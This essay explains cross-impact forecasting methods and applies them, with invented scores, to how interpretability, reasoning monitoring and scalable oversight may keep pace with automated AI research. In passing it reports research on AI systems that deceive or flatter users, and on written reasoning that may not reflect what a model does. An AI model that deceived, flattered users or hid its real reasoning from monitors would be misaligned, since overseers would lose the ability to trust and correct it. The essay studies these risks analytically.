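# Cross-impact methods for modelling how AI alignment techniques depend on capability advances

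## Cross-impact methods and the dependencies they would have to capture

Cross-impact methods are techniques for working out how several uncertain developments might turn out together. Experts judge how each development would affect each of the others, an analyst collects the judgements in a table (the cross-impact matrix), and a calculation turns the table into scenarios, each of which combines one outcome for every development. Planners have applied the methods since the late 1960s in fields such as energy policy, air traffic and the car industry. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to check that they do. It looks like a natural further use for the methods, because progress in alignment depends heavily on what AI systems can do.

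Suppose AI systems become able to carry out most AI research. Interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, could then advance much faster, but the people in charge could also fall further behind the systems they oversee. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses this in terms of an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for review, and AI tools could take over some of the checking. It could also widen the gap, because automated researchers might produce more experiments and code than people can check, perhaps using ideas that people struggle to follow, and a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people who know its systems well enough to spot a mistake.

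Chan and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger, but they propose measurements that would help to find out. They also point out that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because its progress is harder to measure. Interpretability research may therefore fall behind capabilities research even if it gets faster.

### Alignment techniques and capability milestones

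An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system pursue its developers' intended goals, or to check that it does. Interpretability is mostly for checking. Developers train a model instead of writing it line by line, so they do not know in advance how it will arrive at an answer. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal computations to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. They often look for a "circuit", a part of the network that carries out a specific computation. AI agents can already do some of this work, including designing experiments, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's apparent agreement with human-written explanations can hide problems.

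Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In reasoning monitoring, a person or another AI system reads this text to detect misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues list such text among the possible benefits of automation, because AI systems leave fuller records than human researchers do. The benefit depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people, or weaker models, judge the work of more capable models. For example, a reviewer who could not have written a program might still be able to judge it if a second AI system points out the doubtful passages. Scalable oversight depends on capabilities by definition, because the overseers' job gets harder each time the models improve.

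The other side of the dependency consists of capability milestones, which are defined levels of AI ability, such as AI doing most AI research. These need careful definition. Chan and colleagues separate what AI systems can do in tests from how much research work companies actually give them, and the two may change at different times. Automation also comes in degrees, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that handle every stage.

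How much alignment research AI does matters a great deal for alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents working as researchers have found ways to reduce ten familiar failures, among them deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people are likely to find errors in such research harder to identify than errors in human work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) welcomes some help from AI but considers full automation of alignment research close to a contradiction, because building the final automated researcher would be the last piece of alignment work that people do. If Conitzer is right, an analyst should not treat "AI helps with alignment research" and "AI does all alignment research" as a weaker and a stronger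 version of one influence, because they may have quite different consequences.

Alignment work also affects capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives examples of influence in both directions and warns that safety work can hasten the risks it aims to reduce by making models more capable in general. It therefore asks safety researchers to report how their work affects capabilities alongside their safety results. A model of these dependencies must be able to represent such feedback.

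### From a card game to two families of methods

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the first cross-impact method in 1966. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that they wanted to know whether forecasters could work from perceptions of how future events affect one another. They put the idea into a card game, *Future*, and the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies around its hundredth anniversary.

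Each card described a future event and gave its probability, which rested largely on Gordon and Helmer's own judgement. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events, such as raising that of event 12 by 10 percent and lowering that of event 53 by 15 percent. Players could also invest in events, and sometimes the best move was to invest in one that would make the event they wanted more likely later. Someone funding alignment research faces a similar choice between paying for interpretability directly and paying for tools that would speed it up.

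In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program at the University of California, Los Angeles. They expressed the impacts as coefficients from -10 to +10. The program took the events in random order, determined whether each one occurred, and adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events after each result. It repeated this process many times. The share of runs in which an event occurred became its new probability.

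In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo sort the many later variants into simulations that work like the original game, methods that estimate a probability for every scenario, and methods that avoid probabilities. The variants differ mainly in how they treat probabilities. In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues note that researchers largely developed the early methods within probability theory, and that some later approaches abandoned that basis.

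One reason for cutting it is that experts find it hard to give numbers that obey the laws of probability. A sample matrix on the chemical industry in Gordon's paper shows how easily they can get this wrong. It gives computer-based chemical research a 25 percent chance and declining returns on conventional research a 20 percent chance. If returns decline, the chance of computer-based research rises to 50 percent; if computer-based research arrives, the chance of declining returns falls to 5 percent. These changes make sense as causal effects, since poor returns push companies towards computers, which then relieve the problem. But the two entries conflict as conditional probabilities, because the first implies that both events happen in 10 futures out of 100 and the second implies that they do in about one.

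Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed the best-known cross-impact method without probabilities in 2001 and published it in 2006. In cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), experts score how strongly one outcome promotes or hinders another, and the calculation adds up the scores. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) presents this approach partly as an answer to critics who objected to basing complex quantitative calculations on expert judgement. Roponen and Salo point out that, because CIB does not use probabilities, users cannot combine its results with probabilistic risk analysis.

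### How to read a matrix

The factors in a CIB matrix are called "descriptors", and each has a few alternative states. Scalable oversight could be a descriptor with the states "keeps pace" and "lags". The fragment below shows how two other developments might affect it, using invented scores on the usual scale from -3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

| If this state occurs | Scalable oversight: keeps pace | Scalable oversight: lags |
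|---|---:|---:|
| Automation of AI research: AI does most of it | -2 | +2 |
| Interpretability: advances quickly | +1 | -1 |

Each row contains the effects of one state. The first row shows, from left to right, that AI doing most AI research makes it moderately harder for oversight to keep pace and moderately promotes the state in which oversight lags. The second row has the opposite signs and smaller numbers, on the assumption that a better view of a model's insides helps overseers somewhat.

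Each column contains all the impacts on one state. "Keeps pace" receives -2 and +1, for a total of -1, while "lags" receives +2 and -1, for a total of +1. If both row states hold and nothing else affects oversight, "lags" has more support. Weimer-Jehle calls the two totals together an impact balance.

A full matrix would also have rows for scalable oversight, because every descriptor can be both a source and a target of influence. The effect of automation on oversight and the effect of oversight on automation would have separate cells, and their scores could differ. For instance, companies with good ways of checking AI-written research may be more willing to automate more of it, so the effect of oversight on automation would get a positive score even though automation makes oversight harder.

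Each score should also cover only direct influence. AI research automation might help oversight indirectly, by speeding up interpretability. An expert who included this in the score for automation's effect on oversight would count it twice, since the matrix already has separate entries for automation's effect on interpretability and interpretability's effect on oversight.

Probabilistic variants can keep the same layout but put different values in the cells. In Roponen and Salo's version, each cell holds a cross-impact multiplier, the factor by which the probability of one outcome changes once another is known to occur. A multiplier of 0.5 would mean that knowing AI does most AI research halves the probability that oversight keeps pace. It would not by itself mean that one development causes or precedes the other.

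The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of descriptors. Ten descriptors form 90 directed pairs. If each descriptor has two states, every pair needs four scores, so the full matrix has 360. Gordon counts 1,560 judgements for 40 events and suggests that the experts may tire before they finish.

### What it means to represent a dependency

Saying that a matrix can "represent" how alignment depends on capabilities could mean at least three different things.

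The least demanding use of a cross-impact matrix is to record a dependency. An expert who writes -2 in a cell, ideally with a reason, has turned a vague worry into something a colleague can dispute. This is useful even if nobody runs a calculation. Gordon thought that what people learn while filling in the matrix was one of the main benefits of the exercise. But a single number for a pair of states leaves no obvious place for an influence that exists only when some third condition holds, and Gordon conceded that the important interactions may involve three or more events.

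Deriving what many dependencies jointly imply is more ambitious, and people are poor at it without help. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, observes that ten factors with three possible developments each can combine in about 59,000 ways, too many for anyone to go through in their head. In a small example from his 2009 paper, five people each agree with a statement, disagree or stay indifferent, and a matrix contains scores for how they influence one another. Of the 243 possible combinations, only two are consistent, meaning that no person has another opinion with stronger support from the rest of the group. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly and no expert entered that result in the matrix. Similarly, a matrix on AI might show that fast interpretability research and lagging oversight tend to occur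 together, even if no one had scored them as belonging together. The result would be no more reliable than the scores.

Estimating how likely a scenario is takes more information than checking whether it is consistent. The impact balances in a CIB matrix are not probabilities, and finding two consistent scenarios doesn't mean each has a 50 percent chance. A research group looking for neglected connections can do without probabilities, but a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release will probably want to know how likely the bad outcomes are.

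*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) encourages developers of advanced AI to use cross-impact analysis before especially important decisions, such as releasing a new model. It lists several benefits, including forecasts of how likely events are if other events occur, scenarios of how the future may unfold, and a way to see how a decision affects everything else. A qualitative matrix can provide the scenarios and, with some changes, show the effects of a decision, but it cannot provide the probabilities. The paper found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis is accurate, but no empirical studies of its accuracy.

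There are three positions on which method to use, reflecting different views of what matters most. Supporters of CIB favour a matrix of rough scores for subjects that people understand only qualitatively. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the Stuttgart group behind the method, describes these as subjects that people cannot work through by mental analysis. Supporters of probabilistic cross-impact analysis, such as Salo and colleagues, hold that when the stakes are high, analysts should translate expert judgements into probabilities over all possible scenarios, because otherwise they have no coherent way to check whether they are underestimating the risk. The third position is that pairwise matrices are the wrong starting point for AI, and that causal maps, forecasts of one event conditional on another, or quantitative models of AI progress would capture the dependencies better.

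## The case for cross-impact balance analysis

CIB is meant for subjects that people know mostly qualitatively and cannot work through in their heads. Weimer-Jehle argues that a mathematical simulation of such a subject would be hard to believe. Alignment seems to be one of these subjects. An interpretability researcher may have good reasons to expect more capable research agents to speed up the field, but no basis for an equation for the size of the effect.

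Part of the argument for cross-impact balance analysis is that people can't reliably weigh many interactions at once without help. Herman Kahn, the creator of the modern scenario concept, held that scenario writers should above all think about the problem, and that formal techniques distract them. The intuitive approach that grew out of this view remains the most widely used, except probably for scientific scenarios. Weimer-Jehle answers it with findings from psychology. In 1956 George Miller reviewed experiments and concluded that people can reliably process about seven interacting elements at once, give or take two, and later research suggests the limit is lower. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another. In practice, roughly half of the possible influences matter on average, so the writer would have to weigh about 45 relationships together.

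Miller's experiments involved tasks such as telling stimuli apart and repeating lists of items. Scenario writers can take notes and argue for days, so the number seven does not apply to them directly. But notes do not help much with the tens of thousands of combinations that ten factors allow, and a group that stops after finding a few plausible ones cannot know what it missed. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012), Schweizer and Kriegler raised a similar concern about environmental research. They noted that critics fault the dominant way of writing storylines for lacking a proper check that the parts fit together, and that the lack of a check could artificially narrow the range of futures researchers consider.

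Other objections to CIB come from people who prefer quantitative models. Many of them accept that factors nobody can measure may shape events, especially where human decisions are involved, but they think including such factors loses so much rigour that it is better to leave them out. Weimer-Jehle sets out the opposing argument of CIB's supporters, that exact methods produce "pseudoprecision" if they exclude essential factors merely because these do not suit the technique. He cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who found that decision-makers tend to fit the problem to the methods they already know. In the case of AI, a forecaster might model computing power and algorithmic progress in detail but leave out whether companies act on what their overseers find, because no data series exists for it. Weimer-Jehle thinks the arguments have to be weighed afresh for each topic, and does not conclude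 that qualitative methods are better in general.

Schweizer defended CIB in 2020 by comparing it with an old debate in psychology. As Weimer-Jehle recounts, the psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 over whether experts discussing a case or a formal rule combining the data would better predict individual outcomes, such as whether an offender will reoffend. The evidence has favoured formal rules, or "mechanical reasoning". Schweizer likens a scenario workshop to the case discussion and CIB to the formal rule.

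The comparison gives CIB only limited support. Psychologists could check predictions against what patients and offenders later did, but nobody can yet check long-range AI scenarios like this. CIB also relies on experts for its scores and replaces their judgement only in combining them. Still, people are likely to struggle most with that step. Weimer-Jehle grants that human reasoning is deeper and more adaptable than any mechanical procedure, but argues that the procedure does better when a problem requires a very large number of simple checks, as chess does.

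### From scores to consistent scenarios

A descriptor's states must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that every scenario contains exactly one of them. The calculation also works with fractional scores and scores outside the usual scale.

The five-person example from Weimer-Jehle's 2009 paper shows how the calculation turns scores into scenarios. Its descriptors are the opinions of Tom, Nancy, Ray, Helen and Max, and the scores describe who listens to whom:

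- Tom thinks highly of Helen, whose opinion pulls him with a strength of 3. Max pulls him with a strength of 2.
- Nancy takes notice of Helen (strength 2) only when Helen agrees. Max has a slight influence on her (strength 1).
- Ray strongly prefers the opposite of whatever Max thinks (strength 3) and leans towards indifference if Max has no opinion. Helen also pulls him towards her own view (strength 2).
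- Helen listens only to Ray (strength 2).
- Max listens to Nancy (strength 2) and to Tom (strength 1).

Suppose that Tom is indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. The table shows the resulting impact balances.

| Person | Opinion in the scenario | Score for agreeing | Score for indifference | Score for disagreeing |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tom | indifferent | +1 | 0 | -1 |
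| Nancy | disagrees | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| Ray | agrees | +5 | 0 | -5 |
| Helen | agrees | +2 | 0 | -2 |
| Max | disagrees | -2 | 0 | +2 |

Tom's +1 for agreeing is the sum of +3 from Helen, who agrees, and -2 from Max, who does not. Agreement therefore has more support than the indifference the scenario assumes for him. Nancy's opinion also conflicts with the influences on her. The scenario fails the test because of Tom and Nancy, even though Ray, Helen and Max all hold the opinion with the highest score.

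In general, a scenario is consistent if the following holds for every descriptor j and every state l that j could have:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of descriptor i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for that state's influence on state l of descriptor j. The left side adds up the support for descriptor j's state in the scenario, and the right side adds up the support for an alternative state. Ties pass the test. The formula treats influences as additive, but Weimer-Jehle has proved that a matrix with enough auxiliary descriptors can still reproduce any system with a finite number of states.

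The margin of consistency measures by how much a scenario passes or fails the consistency test. For each descriptor, the analyst subtracts the highest score among the alternative states from the score of the state in the scenario. In the table this gives -1 for Tom, -2 for Nancy, +5 for Ray, and +2 each for Helen and Max. The scenario's margin is the lowest of these values, -2, so strong support for Ray's opinion cannot make up for the contradiction in Nancy's.

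In one of the two consistent scenarios, all five people are indifferent. Its margin is zero because nobody in it influences Tom, Nancy, Helen or Max, so the three options tie for each of them. In the other, which has a margin of 1, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Ray's opinion is secure, with a margin of 5, but Tom, Nancy and Max would each change their minds if the balance shifted by slightly more than a point.

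Because the scores are rough, analysts sometimes accept scenarios that are not perfectly consistent. Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book gives thresholds, based on the number of descriptors, below which an inconsistency is not significant. A strict cut-off at zero could discard a scenario over a single point that an expert might easily have scored differently.

### Succession, attractors and cycles

An analyst can find the consistent scenarios by testing every combination of descriptor states. Succession also finds them, and it shows how the inconsistent scenarios relate to them. The usual rule is to switch every inconsistent descriptor to its best-supported state at the same time, recalculate the balances, and repeat.

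In the scenario from the table, Tom and Nancy switch to agreement because of Helen. Their agreement then wins over Max. Ray, who opposes Max, switches to disagreement, Helen follows Ray, and Tom follows Helen. After these five steps nobody has a reason to switch again, and the group has reached the second consistent scenario. Helen's initial agreement eventually leads to her own disagreement. Few people would predict this from the individual scores, although each step is easy to follow.

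Weimer-Jehle uses the term "attractor" for a scenario, or a repeating series of scenarios, in which succession ends. The weight of an attractor is the number of starting scenarios that lead to it, including its own members. Under the usual rule, 242 of the 243 scenarios in the example lead to the split between Nancy and Max and the other three people. The remaining scenario, in which everyone is indifferent, leads to itself.

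These weights count starting points, and nothing in the matrix implies that all starting points are equally likely, so they aren't odds of 242 to 1. The weights may also depend on the succession rule, and Weimer-Jehle describes three alternatives to the usual one. Under the first, descriptors can move only to a neighbouring state, so Tom would have to pass through indifference on his way from agreement to disagreement. The second changes only the descriptor with the greatest inconsistency, because the strongest pressure is assumed to produce the fastest reaction. Under the third, the analyst lists the descriptors from fastest to slowest and adjusts only the first inconsistent one at each step. All four rules lead to the same consistent scenarios but can produce different weights and cycles, so the list of consistent scenarios is the more robust result, however the steps relate to real time.

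Some matrices have no consistent scenario at all. Take two descriptors from the AI example, with invented scores of 2 throughout. If AI does most AI research, oversight lags; if it does little, oversight keeps pace. In the other direction, companies automate more research when oversight keeps pace and cut back when it lags. Each of the four combinations contains a contradiction. Starting from extensive automation and good oversight, succession runs as follows:

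1. Oversight falls behind.
2. Companies reduce automation.
3. Oversight catches up.
4. Companies automate more again, which restores the starting point.

Every matrix has at least one attractor, because the number of scenarios is finite and succession must eventually revisit one. Weimer-Jehle shows that a matrix always has a consistent scenario if each influence has an equally strong counterpart with the same sign in the opposite direction. If the counterparts have opposite signs, as they do here, it usually has none. The cycle suggests that the experts' judgements describe a situation with no stable state. An analyst who looked only for consistent scenarios would find none here and might conclude instead that the experts had made a mistake.

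### Which changes to the scores leave the result alone

Critics might reasonably ask why a score should be 2 instead of 3. Part of the answer is that four invariance rules specify changes to the scores that cannot affect the consistent scenarios, the course of succession, the cycles or the weights. Weimer-Jehle proves each rule in a few lines.

The first rule allows an analyst to add the same number to all the scores that one state gives to the states of another descriptor. Suppose the state "AI does most AI research" gives -2 to "oversight keeps pace" and +2 to "oversight lags". Adding 2 to both produces 0 and +4. The gap is still 4, and only the gap affects the comparison between the two states. Analysts use this rule to make each group of scores add up to zero. The matrix is then easier to read, because support for one state appears as pressure against its alternatives.

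Under the second rule, multiplying all the scores for influences on one descriptor by the same positive number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged. This is useful when different specialists fill in different parts of the matrix, because the person scoring the influences on interpretability might habitually use numbers twice as large as everyone else's. The third rule extends this to the whole matrix, so a project can multiply every score by ten, turning a scale up to 3 into one up to 30, and get the same consistent scenarios. However, doubling the scores for influences on interpretability also doubles its margin, and a reader who compared it with the margin for oversight could mistake one expert's scoring habit for greater stability.

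The fourth rule covers pressure that is always present. If an analyst adds 1 to the score for every automation state's effect on "oversight lags" and subtracts 1 from the score for every interpretability state's effect on it, the changes cancel out, because each scenario contains one state of automation and one of interpretability. Experts who agree that oversight generally tends to lag therefore do not need to settle which of the two descriptors' scores should include that tendency.

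None of the rules covers a change in the relative strength of two influences on the same target. In the opinion example, Helen influences Tom with a strength of 3, and Max influences him with a strength of 2. If an expert had reversed the two scores, Tom would side with Max in the split scenario, and that scenario would no longer show a link between Tom's and Ray's opinions. The matrix would still have two consistent scenarios out of 243, but anyone interested in Tom would draw the opposite conclusion about him.

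Under these rules, the absolute size of the numbers has little meaning, so one objection about false precision does not apply. But a result can still be falsely precise if it depends on one influence being slightly stronger than another. Such comparisons may be hard to make for alignment. An expert may be confident that more capable research agents help interpretability and that larger, less familiar models hinder it, but much less sure which effect is stronger.

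### What supporters claim for the scenarios

Weimer-Jehle lists traceability among the strengths of CIB. For any state in a scenario, an analyst can find the influences for and against it in the matrix. Tom disagrees in the split scenario because Helen's pull on him outweighs Max's, and a colleague who doubts this knows which two scores to question. People who produce scenarios through workshop discussion may have equally good reasons, but outsiders would find it harder to reconstruct those reasons or see what would follow from changing one.

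Another claimed strength is that the method checks every combination of states, including ones that no participant would have thought to propose, and some of these may turn out to be consistent. The 2023 book teaches the method with an invented country called Somewhereland, which has 486 possible scenarios, of which ten are consistent. But the method can only check combinations of the descriptors and states that the analyst has included, and Weimer-Jehle counts the limits to this completeness among the method's weaknesses. For example, if nobody adds a descriptor for a sudden drop in AI investment, no scenario will include such a drop.

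An analyst can also use a finished matrix to examine scenarios from other sources. Weimer-Jehle demonstrates this with a set of intuitive scenarios for transport in an invented city, and finds inconsistencies in one of them. An analyst could do the same for a published story about the future of AI by translating its events into states and checking which of them lack support. The check would show which influences the story's author needs to defend, but it would not refute the story, since the author might disagree with the scores.

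Cross-impact balance analysis can also include decisions and shocks. The book evaluates policies to improve a water supply by comparing the consistent scenarios with and without each intervention. For Somewhereland, it adds a global economic crisis and recalculates the scenarios. A funder of alignment research could make a similar comparison to see whether faster progress in interpretability removes the scenarios in which oversight lags or leaves most of them in place.

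Supporters do not present the results as forecasts. Weimer-Jehle describes scenarios as sketches of alternative futures that help people test their plans, and notes that CIB studies mental models of reality rather than reality itself. If oversight lagged in every consistent scenario of an AI matrix, the experts' combined judgements would leave no stable way for it to keep pace. The experts could all be wrong, or they could have omitted an influence that would change the result. The result would still be useful if some of them had expected oversight to keep pace, because their own scores would contradict that expectation.

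Users cannot count on a convenient number of scenarios either. Most probably hope for three to six clearly different ones, and Weimer-Jehle reports that CIB often produces them. But a matrix may produce only one scenario, or a great many that differ in minor details. He treats these results as information about the relationships in the matrix, and advises users to find out why their expectations and scores differ.

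### The difference from morphological analysis

Morphological analysis is a related method that requires less from experts. It also begins with a set of factors and a few states for each. The analyst then rules out pairs of states that cannot occur together and keeps every combination that contains none of those pairs.

Morphological analysis and CIB can give very different results. In the example of automation and oversight, all four combinations are possible. Companies can automate most of their research while oversight lags, at least for some time, and they can automate little while oversight is good. Morphological analysis would therefore keep all four combinations, but CIB keeps none because each contains a pressure towards change. The results differ because a list of compatible pairs does not record the direction of influence. It cannot show that automation hinders oversight while good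 oversight encourages automation.

CIB also allows for tensions that another influence outweighs. In the split scenario, Max agrees and pulls Tom towards agreement, yet Tom disagrees. An analyst who instead judged only whether this pair of opinions was compatible would either rule it out and lose the scenario, or allow it and have no record of the conflict or of Helen's part in it. This is a considerable advantage for modelling alignment techniques, which are likely to face helpful and harmful influences at the same time.

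CIB's stricter test can discard futures that are possible but lack support in the matrix. For example, competition might lead companies to keep automating even though oversight lags. If the matrix has no descriptor for competition, CIB will reject this combination, which morphological analysis would have kept. CIB also takes more work. With ten factors of two states each, a CIB matrix needs 360 scores, while morphological analysis needs 180 judgements of whether two states can coexist. The extra effort may not be worthwhile for an analyst who only wants to rule out impossible combinations.

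## The case for putting probabilities on scenarios

A company might use a cross-impact matrix to help decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. If CIB produces a handful of consistent scenarios and oversight keeps pace in all of them, the company might conclude that the risk is low. Salo and colleagues object to this kind of inference. They have few objections to non-probabilistic methods when the stakes are modest or the main purpose is learning, but they consider these methods unsuitable for risk assessment because the discarded scenarios may account for much of the risk.

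Their standard comes from fields such as nuclear waste disposal, where risk estimates often have to be "conservative", meaning that they may exceed the true risk but must not fall below it. An estimate that is too high leads to unnecessary precautions, while one that is too low can cost lives. The probability that some harm Z exceeds a limit θ is

P(Z > θ) = Σₛ P(Z > θ | s) · P(s)

where the sum covers every possible scenario s. No term can be negative, so leaving scenarios out lowers the total unless the analyst raises other terms to compensate.

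CIB can leave out nearly all possible scenarios. In Weimer-Jehle's 2006 example, only 3 of 324 scenarios are consistent. If each of the other 321 had a 0.1 percent chance of happening, there would still be a 32 percent chance that one of them would happen.

The example of automation and oversight shows how CIB can exclude a dangerous scenario. The method rejects the combination in which AI does most AI research and oversight lags, because companies would respond by automating less. But they would probably take time to do so, and an accident could happen in the meantime.

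Salo and colleagues concede that CIB users can guard against this by adding dangerous scenarios and making some allowance for the rest, but without probabilities an analyst cannot check whether the allowance is large enough.

### From judgements to bounds on the risk

Salo and colleagues keep every scenario and treat its probability as an unknown. Each expert statement constrains these unknowns. An expert might give a range for the probability of one outcome, or for how much one outcome changes the probability of another. The analyst also needs an estimate of the harm in each scenario. An optimisation program then finds the highest and lowest overall risk consistent with the constraints.

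In an example with invented numbers, experts give a 70 percent chance that oversight lags and a 50 percent chance that AI does most AI research. If both happen, there is a 10 percent chance of a serious accident; otherwise there is none. The two developments must coincide in 20 to 50 percent of futures, so the risk of an accident is between 2 and 5 percent. The experts add that if AI does most of the research, lagging oversight is between 1 and 1.2 times as likely as its overall 70 percent. This narrows the overlap to between 35 and 42 percent, and the risk to between 3.5 and 4.2 percent.

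The analyst compares this range with the highest risk the company will tolerate. The whole range is acceptable if that limit is 4.5 percent, and none of it is if the limit is 3 percent. A limit of 4 percent falls inside the range, so the experts would have to supply more information before anyone could decide.

Salo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. Nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow and the decay of the barriers, combine into 1,152 scenarios. Each scenario has a probability that the radiation dose to people exceeds a safety limit. When the analysts use only the probability ranges for individual outcomes, the overall chance of exceeding the limit is at most 0.576. Adding multipliers for pairs of factors with a known causal link lowers this bound only to 0.571. The bound falls to 0.427 when the analysts also state that six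 of the factors are almost independent of one another, with multipliers between 0.995 and 1.005.

Some causal links in the example are strong. A major earthquake makes rapid decay of the barriers about 1.6 to 7 times as likely. But a major earthquake has less than a 1 percent chance of happening, and the links leave many other combinations unrestricted. Salo and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the number and tightness of the near-independence constraints.

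This is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply the method to alignment. Interpretability, oversight and research automation all depend on how capable AI models become, so experts could not plausibly declare many of them independent of one another. Without such statements, the bounds might remain too wide to settle a decision. The Dessel analysts could also take their ranges from an existing probabilistic model of the repository and their radiation dose figures from earlier studies. An alignment study would have to get most of the equivalent numbers from experts. Even for Dessel, Salo and colleagues present the results as an illustration and draw no conclusion about the repository's safety.

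### Early attempts to make the probabilities add up

Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, describes the rule by which Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program adjusted probabilities. In simplified notation, an event that happens changes another event's probability from P to

P′ = P ± s · P(1 − P)

The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how strong the impact is and how long it has had to take effect. The sign is positive if the first event promotes the second and negative if it hinders the second. The program made 1,000 random runs (a Monte Carlo simulation).

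The rule keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but Gordon and Hayward chose it largely for convenience and intuitive appeal. One of its critics, Enzer, pointed out that it arbitrarily limits how much a probability can change. A 20 percent chance can never rise above 36 percent, however strong the impact. Enzer later multiplied the odds instead, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those by 20 gives 5 to 1, or about 83 percent.

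A better rule for adjusting probabilities doesn't help if the experts' estimates contradict one another. Two other critics, Mitchell and Tydeman, complained that Gordon and Hayward's procedure had no way to preserve even the basic relationships between two probabilities. The simulation would produce results even from an impossible set of judgements. It could also miss rare scenarios. A scenario with a one in 10,000 chance will probably not appear in 1,000 runs, yet it may be the one that matters most for safety.

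In 1971 Norman Dalkey proposed calculating scenario probabilities directly from a matrix that obeys the laws of probability. This clarified what experts had to produce but didn't make it easier to produce. Dalkey also saw that judgements about pairs of events do not determine how likely a whole scenario is, so the analyst needs either judgements about larger groups of events or a defensible assumption about them.

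Murray Turoff took nearly the opposite approach in 1972 and assumed that experts' estimates were consistent. He rejected Gordon's Monte Carlo procedure because, in his view, its assumptions implied that the experts were inconsistent. In Turoff's method, a computer showed the experts what their answers implied, and the experts revised those answers until the model behaved as they expected. Turoff and Bañuls (2011) describe the transformation behind this approach. It converts probabilities into impact factors on a scale from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero meaning even odds.

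Mitchell and Tydeman did not accept Turoff's assumption. They reported that questions about conditional probabilities often confused participants. When asked how likely B is if A occurs, many estimated how likely B is if A occurs first. Those answers need not obey the usual rules for conditional probabilities, because "A first, then B" and "B first, then A" are different events. Some of the apparent incoherence may therefore have come from ambiguous questions rather than poor judgement.

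Other researchers corrected the answers by computer. Panula-Ontto's *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight* describes the French method SMIC, which adjusts experts' probabilities as little as possible to make them consistent. Its developer, Michel Godet, recommended no more than six events. That allows only 64 scenarios, which is very few for a subject like AI.

Jackson and Lawton (1976) reached the harshest verdict in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, concluding that these problems ruled out cross-impact analysis as a quantitative technique "in its present form". They still recommended it for promoting discussion, and believed some results could serve as a rough guide. They also suggested replacing the Monte Carlo simulation with bounds on the chance that several events occur together. Salo and colleagues' bounds on risk, published more than four decades later,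 follow a similar idea.

### Two readings of a multiplier

An expert can easily make a judgement that sounds reasonable but is impossible. Suppose *a*, "oversight keeps pace", has a probability of 0.3 and *b*, "interpretability advances quickly", has a probability of 0.5. An expert believes that *b* considerably helps *a* and gives a multiplier of 3.

Salo and colleagues define the multiplier as a ratio of probabilities, and Roponen and Salo adopt the same definition:

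P(a|b) = C · P(a) = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9

If oversight kept pace in 90 percent of the futures where interpretability advances quickly, both would happen in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent of all futures. But the expert has already said that oversight keeps pace in only 30 percent. P(a|b) cannot exceed P(a)/P(b), which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the expert can multiply the original 30 percent by at most 2. Salo and colleagues derive the general limit on this multiplier, which is 1 divided by the larger of the two probabilities.

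The alternative is to apply the multiplier to the odds. This reading does not appear in either journal paper, but it is the subject of a student thesis that Salo supervised at Aalto University. The plan for the thesis, Haapasalo (2024), in *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis*, gives the formula:

P(a|b) = C · P(a) / (1 − P(a) + C · P(a)) = 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.5625

This is below the limit of 0.6, so the expert's three numbers can now all be true. The table also shows what each reading implies if interpretability does not advance quickly.

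| Reading of the multiplier | Chance that oversight keeps pace if interpretability advances quickly | Chance if it does not | Possible? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ratio of probabilities, 3 | 90% | -30% | No |
| Ratio of probabilities, 2 | 60% | 0% | Yes |
| Odds, 3 | 56.25% | 3.75% | Yes |

In the second row, a ratio of 2 means that oversight could keep pace only if interpretability advanced quickly. An expert who only wanted to express a strong influence might be surprised to have described a necessary condition.

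The odds reading can still give an impossible probability. Its result is always below 1 but can exceed the limit of P(a)/P(b). If the chance of quick progress in interpretability were 0.6 instead of 0.5, that limit would fall to 0.5, and 0.5625 would be impossible too.

The odds reading also loses a convenient property of the ratio, which is the same in both directions and so halves the number of questions experts must answer. In the example, an expert who says that quick progress in interpretability multiplies the odds of good oversight by 3 also implies that good oversight multiplies the odds of quick progress in interpretability by 15, and few experts would notice this without a computer.

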